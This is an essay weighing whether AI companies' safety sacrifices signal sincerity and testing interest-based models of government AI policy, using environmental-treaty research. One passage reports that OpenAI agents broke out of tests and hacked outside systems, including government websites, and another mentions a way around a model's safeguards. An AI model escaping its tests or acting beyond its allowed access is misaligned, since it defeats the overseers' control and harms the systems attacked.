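By the same formula as before, a sincere developer gives something up only if the cost is no more than b + s. Anthropic would probably have lost its place among the leading developers if it had given up the computing deals. It kept them, so either it values safety less than staying at the frontier or it thinks staying there is good for safety. Amodei gives the second explanation. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly.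 He says this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. We would expect him to make the deals if he believes this, but we would expect an opportunist to make them too.

If the strategy works, competitors should copy Anthropic's safeguards, which can be checked. Several have adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that pressure from regulators on all of them could explain this equally well. Better evidence would be a safeguard that no regulator had asked for and that competitors adopted soon after Anthropic did.

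The spending on automated research is more awkward for Amodei, because in his September essay he gave AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down. He replies to Calvin that this spending was ordinary business and came before the essay. That reply is reasonable but limited, so we should look at what Anthropic did after the essay.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that a security incident had caused the delay. If one had, the delay would be weaker evidence of sincere concern, because the company might have had no choice.

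Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is willing to accept alone about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. These are real sacrifices, and they came after the warning, so they are better evidence than anything in the two lists of whether Amodei meant what he wrote in September. But Anthropic is still using AI to speed up AI research.

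### When an ulterior motive is a fair suggestion

Amodei said in his reply that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. He is right, but that doesn't refute any of the suggestions, and some may be true. A suggestion deserves an answer only if something could count against it.

The suggestion that Anthropic delayed Mythos because it was short of chips is a good one, because it names a specific constraint and the company's records of when its chips arrived could prove it wrong. The suggestion that Anthropic refuses Chinese customers to prevent copying is also good, because it implies a narrower ban than the one Anthropic adopted.

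Explanations that appeal to publicity are often worse. In April, Altman treated Anthropic's caution over Mythos as a sales technique. In June, after Amazon's chief executive told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, officials reportedly pressed Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, reportedly because it thought the danger was exaggerated, and the government then used export controls to force the withdrawal. Alberto suggests that Anthropic refused because looking like a martyr was good for its image.

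Either explanation could be correct. But someone who accepts both believes that Anthropic benefits from caution and also from resisting demands for caution. They should say what Anthropic could have done in June that would have hurt its image, and how they would have known this in advance. We can check one implication of Alberto's suggestion. A company that wanted to be a martyr would let the dispute drag on, but Anthropic sent staff to Washington within two days to resolve it. One could reply that a martyr also wants people to see it trying to make peace. But then no behavior would contradict the suggestion, so it would no longer be a rival explanation.

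Amodei's race to the top has the same weakness. If being at the frontier helps safety, then almost anything that keeps Anthropic there counts as good for safety, including bigger computing deals, faster releases and weaker promises. To make the strategy testable, Amodei would have to name something profitable that it rules out. The delay of Mythos is one candidate, but his case would be more convincing if he named the next one in advance.

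Critics sometimes explain each item on a list like Amodei's with a different motive, but an explanation that needs several separate motives is less likely to account for the whole list. Suppose an opportunist had a 50% chance of making each of the four sacrifices above and a sincere company had an 80% chance. If the decisions were independent, the opportunist would make all four about 6% of the time and the sincere company about 41% of the time, which favors sincerity by nearly 7 to 1. The true ratio is lower because a company that had decided to build its brand on responsibility would probably make several of these sacrifices together, and because Amodei selected the items.

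The same reasoning applies to people who oppose safety rules. Greg Brockman's family gave $25 million to a group that supports light regulation. To show a sincere belief that strict rules are harmful, the gift would have to be more than he could expect to gain from lighter ones as OpenAI's president. That seems unlikely, given how much strict rules could cost OpenAI. He may well be sincere, but the gift isn't much evidence of it.

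### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had paused training of its most advanced models. The statement came from a named spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, so the pause is a fair case to compare with Anthropic's delays.

The cost depends on how long the pause lasted, which is unclear from Bourgeois's statement. If OpenAI stopped for a week and used the computers to serve customers, it gave up very little. If it stopped for three months while Anthropic and Google kept training, it could have lost billions of dollars in sales. We would also want to know which models it paused and what had to happen before it could resume.

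The pause was obviously useful for OpenAI's reputation. Bourgeois mentioned the pause when reporters asked what the company stood to gain from its warnings, and added that safety starts with what companies like OpenAI do themselves. So b was greater than zero, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI paused in order to have an answer for reporters.

It is also unclear how freely OpenAI chose to pause training. Its agents had broken out of tests and hacked outside systems, including government websites. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that on September 12 Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI withdraw its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety. An opportunistic company might also have paused, because another incident could have led to lawsuits or a shutdown order. Without more details, the pause is only slightly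 better evidence of sincere concern than an essay. OpenAI could make it much more informative by publishing the dates, the reason and the conditions for resuming, and letting an outside evaluator confirm them.

The fact that Anthropic listed first doesn't establish that OpenAI postponed its own share offering, so it isn't enough to count the offering as a second sacrifice. A postponement would be evidence of concern about safety only if OpenAI gave up a date it could have met, and did so for the sake of safety. AI shares swung sharply that autumn, and a company that cared only about money might have preferred to wait for a calmer market. Waiting could even have raised the share price, in which case c was negative. To treat a delay as a costly signal, an analyst would need to know what the bankers expected the shares to fetch on the original date and what reason OpenAI gave its investors.

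### Other aims and other constraints

A costly act can show sincere concern about something other than AI safety. The dispute with the Defense Department is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders object to mass surveillance, but a civil libertarian who thought AI would never be dangerous might have taken the same position. The limit on autonomous weapons is more closely related to safety, since it is partly about keeping humans in control. Refusing Chinese customers shows a commitment to keeping powerful AI from China's government. Amodei argues that this helps safety because democracies with a lead can negotiate from strength, but someone who cared only about American power would support the same policy and might then oppose any slowdown in AI development.

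In the formula, s stands for whatever the developer values besides profit and the benefits of being believed. To show that s represents safety, an analyst should look for a sacrifice that other aims don't explain. The biology filters are better evidence than the dispute with the Pentagon, because it's hard to think of a political cause that the filters serve.

A developer that makes no sacrifice may still be sincerely concerned about safety. According to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits. Competition can make an act too expensive even for a sincere developer. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $550 million if it waited alone, because customers would leave for a competitor, but only $100 million if everyone waited. If b is 300 and s is 200, a sincere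 developer would refuse to wait alone but would agree to wait with the others.

An opportunist with the same b would make the same choices, refusing to pay 550 but paying 100 to look responsible. So when OpenAI or Anthropic says that it would slow down if its competitors did, we can't judge its sincerity from either the offer or its refusal to stop unilaterally. A small developer that is nearly out of money may be as worried as anyone at Anthropic and still have no sacrifice to point to.

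## Testing interest-based explanations of government positions

An analyst can estimate a developer's interest from its financial accounts. Governments publish no comparable record, and they have more interests than developers do, including jobs, tax revenue, military power, the safety of their citizens and the next election. An analyst can therefore even more easily find an interest that fits whatever a government does.

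Political scientists who study environmental treaties have had the same problem. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed measuring two things before looking at what a country demands in a negotiation. Vulnerability is how much damage the pollution does to the country. Abatement cost is what the country would have to spend to reduce the pollution, as a share of its GDP. They rated each as high or low, which gives four roles:

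| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher is a government that would gain a lot from strict rules and could meet them cheaply, so we would expect it to demand them. A dragger would gain little and face high costs, so we would expect it to resist them. Intermediates, which would gain a lot but at high cost, and bystanders, which would gain little but at low cost, should take positions between those two.

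If a country with dying forests and cheap ways to clean up its power plants still opposes strict emissions rules, the model's prediction is wrong for that country.

### Ozone and acid rain

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the model on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and on a European agreement to cut sulfur emissions, which cause acid rain, by at least 30%. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability and relied on what governments knew in the early 1980s, before anyone realized that the ozone layer was thinning most near the poles. For acid rain, however, they had to use data from 1991 to represent the state of ecosystems in 1985, which they called second best.

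*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reports that the model's predictions were largely right for ozone. For acid rain, the model explained only the pushers well, and most other countries were passive whichever role it gave them. Falling costs also had the effect the model implies. For example, West Germany announced that it would phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals after its government concluded that substitutes were nearly ready for sale. But countries also favored stricter rules when their companies could sell the cleaner technology, an interest the two measures leave out.

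The acid rain case shows another difficulty. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the 30% agreement, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain's measured interest, based on its lakes and coal-fired power plants, was the same for both, so it can't explain why they disagreed.

### Two tests on climate change

*Explaining national climate change policies* (Rowlands 1995) applied the model to 24 wealthy countries. Rowlands measured vulnerability by the likely effects of rising seas and of changes in farming, and estimated abatement costs from earlier studies and each country's energy needs. He then predicted whether each country would push for an agreement, resist one or stay passive. His predictions were correct for 11 of the 24 countries.

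If the three categories were equally likely, someone guessing at random would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about 14% of the time. So Rowlands's result is slightly encouraging at best.

A later test, Schuster's undergraduate thesis *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), covered far more countries. Schuster took vulnerability scores from a University of Notre Dame index and used carbon emissions per dollar of GDP to represent abatement cost. Schuster measured each country's actual position by how far its pledge exceeded or fell short of a fair share of the world's emission cuts, then classed the quarter of countries with the best scores as pushers, the next quarter as intermediates, the third as bystanders and the last as draggers.

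The model was exactly right for 37 of 116 countries, or 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Schuster also counted predictions as correct if they missed by only one category, which raised the success rate to 68%, and concluded that the model did rather well. But random guessing would score about 63% by that standard, so the looser count adds almost no support for the model.

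Schuster also found that most countries were more ambitious than the model predicted, but this is an artifact of the cut-offs. Sorting the pledges into quarters guaranteed that 58 countries would count as pushers or intermediates, however little they had promised. The model could predict either category only for countries with high vulnerability, and the vulnerability cut-off put just 44 countries in that group. The model was therefore bound to predict too few ambitious countries.

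*The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) reviews studies of why some countries pledged more than others under the Paris Agreement. Three of the studies used the Notre Dame index to measure vulnerability to climate change. One found that more vulnerable countries pledged more, one found no effect, and one found that they pledged less by at least one measure. The evidence on cost is a little more consistent, since two of three studies found that countries that depend on fossil fuels pledged less.

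Explanations that don't appeal to interest have also had some success. In 1994, Johnson, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, explained the climate policies of three countries by their political cultures, and the theory passed 11 of 15 tests. Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts on the policies of five industrialized countries. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, the experts said that leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of damage. For the United States, however, the experts stressed the high cost of cutting emissions, as the interest-based model would suggest.

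This is a modest record for a model based on things that could be measured, such as skin cancer cases and the price of scrubbers. We should expect a version for AI to do worse, because both the damage and the cost of preventing it are much harder to measure.

### Building a version for AI

For AI, vulnerability means exposure to harm from AI, and abatement cost means what a country would lose if it limited its developers.

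The analyst first has to choose which harm she means. If she means human extinction, every country is equally exposed, so only the cost of restraint would be left to explain why they disagree. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their scheme becomes less reliable when countries differ little on a measure. If she means cyberattacks or lost jobs, exposure varies, and she could measure it by how many public services run online and what share of jobs AI could do.

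For the cost of restraint, she might combine the value of the country's AI developers, the computing power on its territory and how much its armed forces plan to rely on AI. Each of these can be measured in several ways, and the choice matters. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. By that measure China has about twice as much at stake as Britain. As a share of GDP, which is how Sprinz and Vaahtoranta express cost, the figures are about 0.37% for the United States, 0.12% for Britain and 0.05% for China, so Britain has more than twice as much at stake as China. (Neither version includes what the Chinese state spends.)

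Next she scores each country and sets the cut-offs. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are rough guesses to show the procedure. The cost of restraint is the average of the three columns before it.

| | Exposure | Developers | Computing power | Military use | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| European Union | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
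| United Kingdom | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If scores above 5 count as high, the United States is an intermediate, China is a dragger, and the EU and the UK are pushers. These classifications seem plausible, but the only reason for choosing 5 is that it is in the middle. The next table shows the classifications at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off for exposure | Cut-off for cost | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
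|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Intermediate | Dragger | Pusher | Pusher |
| 3.5 | 5 | Intermediate | Intermediate | Pusher | Pusher |
| 6.5 | 5 | Intermediate | Dragger | Bystander | Pusher |
| 7.5 | 5 | Dragger | Dragger | Bystander | Pusher |
| 5 | 3.5 | Intermediate | Dragger | Pusher | Intermediate |

All four change roles at least once, although their scores stay the same. An analyst who picks the cut-offs after seeing how the four behave can make the model fit almost anything.

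No one seems to have published a test of a model like this on national AI positions, so the example is only an illustration. Researchers at Cambridge are studying why countries differ in how they govern AI, according to the Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research center whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, sorts governments by how much control they exert over AI and how concentrated private power is. It describes their positions but doesn't predict them from separate measures of interest.

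*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a measure that the illustration lacks, which is the gap in capabilities between the leading country and the next. A country's incentive to join an agreement may depend heavily on this gap, and may also depend on how strongly its government believes in the risks and benefits of AI. However, the paper assumes that the countries signing an agreement share similar beliefs about both. This is sensible for designing a treaty, but it leaves out the differences in belief that we would need to explain.

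### What the four governments did

The table lists the main events since 2023.

| Date | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | Signs | Signs | Hosts the summit and signs |
| February 2025 | Refuses to sign the Paris summit's statement | Signs | Signs | Refuses, and renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
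| June 2025 | Takes "safety" out of its own institute's name | | | |
| November 2025 | | | Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act | |
| June 2026 | Uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models | | | |
| September 2026 | Trump calls AI risk a "hoax", then signs an accord with AI companies and agrees to a dialogue with China | Agrees to the dialogue | | |
| November 2026 | Trump says some "joint guardrails" with China are needed | Says AI should stay under human control | | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement on human control |

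The Bletchley Declaration is useless for testing the model because every government at the summit signed it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) celebrated that both the United States and China had agreed to a statement about the most extreme risks. But the declaration required nothing of its signatories, so even a dragger could sign it.

The Paris statement looks more informative, but it was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. It had 61 signatories, including China, India and Japan, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the American and British refusals to the language on inclusion and sustainability. The British government said that the text didn't deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. A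 government that wanted stricter safety rules could have refused for the same reason, so an analyst who codes the refusal as resistance to AI safety may be recording the opposite of the government's position.

China doesn't fit the prediction that it would be a dragger, at least in its public statements. Schuster's model also predicted that China and four other countries would be draggers on climate, but they counted as pushers. In later work, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that a dragger may sign an agreement to gain resources or influence over later negotiations, and then barely comply. If so, signing doesn't count against the prediction, and the test is whether China keeps its promises. But the AI declarations contain so few obligations that it would be hard for any country to break them.

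The EU fits the prediction better. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest set of binding AI rules among the four. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses by up to 16 months, a delay that a pusher shouldn't want. The way cost was measured may explain the mismatch. The EU scored low on cost because it has few frontier developers, but the high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices, so much of the burden falls on European companies that use AI. The EU would have scored higher if the analyst had estimated the cost of these particular rules.

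The United States is the hardest of the four to classify. In September, Trump dismissed the danger and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Yet in the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, and three months earlier it had forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The accord is about what we would expect of an intermediate, which wants some protection if it has to give up little to get it, while the posts are what we would expect of a dragger. Moving one cut-off in the model switches the United States between these roles, so a defender of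 the model could claim success either way.

The action against Anthropic is also ambiguous evidence of concern about safety. Officials might have taken it because they feared that Anthropic's models would help hackers, because they disliked the company, or because they wanted to keep powerful technology from foreigners. It would help to check whether the government treated a developer it liked the same way when that developer's models were just as dangerous.

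Spending is a better guide to a government's position than names or speeches. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Since the American economy is roughly eight times larger than Britain's, Britain spends about 60 times as much relative to GDP. On this measure, Britain remained a pusher even after it took "safety" out of its institute's name.

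Even if an analyst settled these coding questions fairly, four actors would be too few to test the explanation. Someone who picked one of the four roles at random for each actor would get at least one right 68% of the time and at least two right 26% of the time. A more useful test would be to predict the positions of 60 countries on a single proposal, such as the agreement Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign in 2027, and publish the predictions beforehand.

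### When the government changes

With so few countries to study, it makes sense to compare each one with itself before and after a change of government. A new government inherits the country's companies, data centers and armed forces. If the country's position reverses within weeks, these can't explain the reversal, because they didn't change. The cause is more likely to be something that came with the new government, such as its ideas, its party or its donors.

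The clearest case is the United States in January 2025. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The policy changed that day, but the country's exposure to AI and its cost of restraint stayed practically the same.

In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its best-known model. Because the party had made the promise six months earlier, the decision came from its program and was not a reaction to new competition.

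CERRE argues that under Trump the federal government has moved from leaving AI to the market toward more influence over the whole industry, in order to beat China. So the new administration dropped safety rules but didn't give up control, which makes a general dislike of government a poor explanation of why it dropped them.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence about party, from state AI laws between 2018 and 2022, including more than 1,700 individual votes by legislators. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI policies, and Democrats were more likely to vote for bills that protect consumers. The parties did not clearly differ on bills that promote economic development. Economic conditions also seem to matter, since states were less likely to adopt AI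 policies when unemployment or inflation rose.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found a similar pattern in 385 more recent bills. Richer, younger and more Democratic states introduced the most bills, and political preferences could outweigh a state's capacity to regulate. Most of the bills dealt with issues such as deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. They show that AI is becoming a partisan issue in America, but not whether the parties differ on catastrophic risk for the same reasons.

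Party explains much less in Britain:

- Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the institute.
- Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025 its government had still not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained.
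- In September 2025 Labour's technology secretary was talking about AI as a race. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, said that countries using AI in their national interest would be the economic superpowers of the future, and that Britain must think like the United States.
- In November 2026 Burnham, also Labour, said that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

In Britain, a Conservative and a Labour prime minister sound alike, while two senior Labour politicians sound very different from each other. If party explains both the British and American cases, it must affect positions differently in each country.

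Burnham's arrival doesn't explain the timing very well either. He became prime minister in July 2026 but didn't make his appeal until November 30. A leader who took office determined to restrain AI would probably have spoken sooner, so something in between may have mattered more than the change of leader.

To tell ideas, party and donors apart, an analyst needs cases in which they don't arrive together. If donors explain the American reversal, Republicans who take no money from AI companies or their investors should be less keen on it than Republicans who do. If party explains it, they should be about equally keen. If ideas explain it, politicians' earlier votes on regulating other new technologies should predict their votes on AI better than either. (Industry money has gone to both parties, which helps, because it allows the same comparison among Democrats.)

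Governments may also take positions because voters favor them. A survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Britain and Germany, among other countries, prefer international rules on AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Burnham's proposal for an international agreement therefore matches British opinion. But if the British already held this view in 2025, it can't explain why the government changed its position in 2026. To check whether opinion shifted, we would need the same survey from both years.

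### The reply that the perceived interest changed

A defender of the interest-based account can reply that governments act on their interests as they see them. Trump may have thought that safety rules would make America lose its lead over China, while Biden thought they would do little harm. On this view, both presidents pursued the national interest, and policy reversed in 2025 because they judged that interest differently.

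Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept a version of this reply. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. The forests had been dying for some time, but Germans' perception of the damage had changed. Researchers can establish that change without looking at Germany's negotiating position, by finding out when the reports of damage appeared and who read them.

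The reply is circular if an analyst's only evidence that Trump saw greater disadvantages in restraint is that he rejected it. She can avoid this circularity in several ways.

A researcher can look for estimates that officials wrote down before the decision, preferably for some other purpose, such as a finance ministry's forecast or an intelligence agency's threat assessment. Perceived interest is a good explanation if officials had raised their estimate of what safety rules would cost before the position changed, but not if their estimates had stayed the same.

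Britain's change in 2026 does reasonably well on this test. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter before his appeal that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Institute also said that AI which improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Burnham mentioned a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This evidence looks a lot like the news about Germany's forests.

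But the institute is part of the government, and it becomes more important if there is a danger that needs testing. An analyst should therefore check whether it sent similar warnings in 2025, when ministers were talking about a race. If it did, the letter doesn't explain why the government's position changed.

Britain might also gain from the agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and the institute will propose new international standards. Britain's interest resembles that of the countries that wanted strict pollution rules because their companies sold the equipment. However, Britain already had the institute in 2025, so this interest explains the change in position no better than British public opinion does.

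Another test is whether people with the same information but different politics changed their minds too. News of damaged forests should worry Germans of every party. DeepSeek's success was public, so if it had made the drawbacks of safety rules seem greater to everybody, Democrats should have turned against them as well. Instead, California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws that CERRE describes as broadly consistent with Biden's approach. That makes new information a less likely explanation of the federal reversal. Republicans and Democrats may still have interpreted the same news differently, but then the difference between the parties would explain most of the reversal.

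The measured interest may also have been less constant than it seemed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Someone who thinks a lead is worth protecting could conclude that America could no longer risk slowing down. Abiri concludes instead that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. The same change can therefore support either policy, so anyone defending the interest-based explanation has to say beforehand which policy it should lead to.

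Abiri thinks politicians keep calling for deregulation because it serves powerful interests, such as companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. But most of his argument is about why deregulation wouldn't make a country safer. To support his claim about motives, he would need to show that politicians with less to gain from the story are less likely to believe it.

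The analyst can also work out what would make the government change its mind again. Trump argues that limits on AI would please only China, and in September he said that Chinese President Xi Jinping would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. A day earlier, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's national security. If Trump fears losing to China, he should become more willing to accept limits once China accepts them too, whereas if he thinks the danger is a hoax, Chinese restraint should make no difference.

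The events that followed fit the fear of losing to China somewhat better. Later in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included that agreement, and neither side has given up anything yet. Trump's party had also just lost both houses of Congress in an election in which AI was an issue, so he may have been thinking of voters.

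Money may also explain Trump's position. In remarks quoted in HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*, he went straight from calling the danger a hoax to saying that data centers make people and states wealthy. If wealth is his main concern, he should accept joint guardrails only as long as they don't slow construction. A proposal to limit American and Chinese data centers equally would distinguish this motive from fear of losing the race, because it would leave America's position relative to China unchanged. A president who feared losing the race could accept it, but one who wanted the wealth from data centers would refuse.
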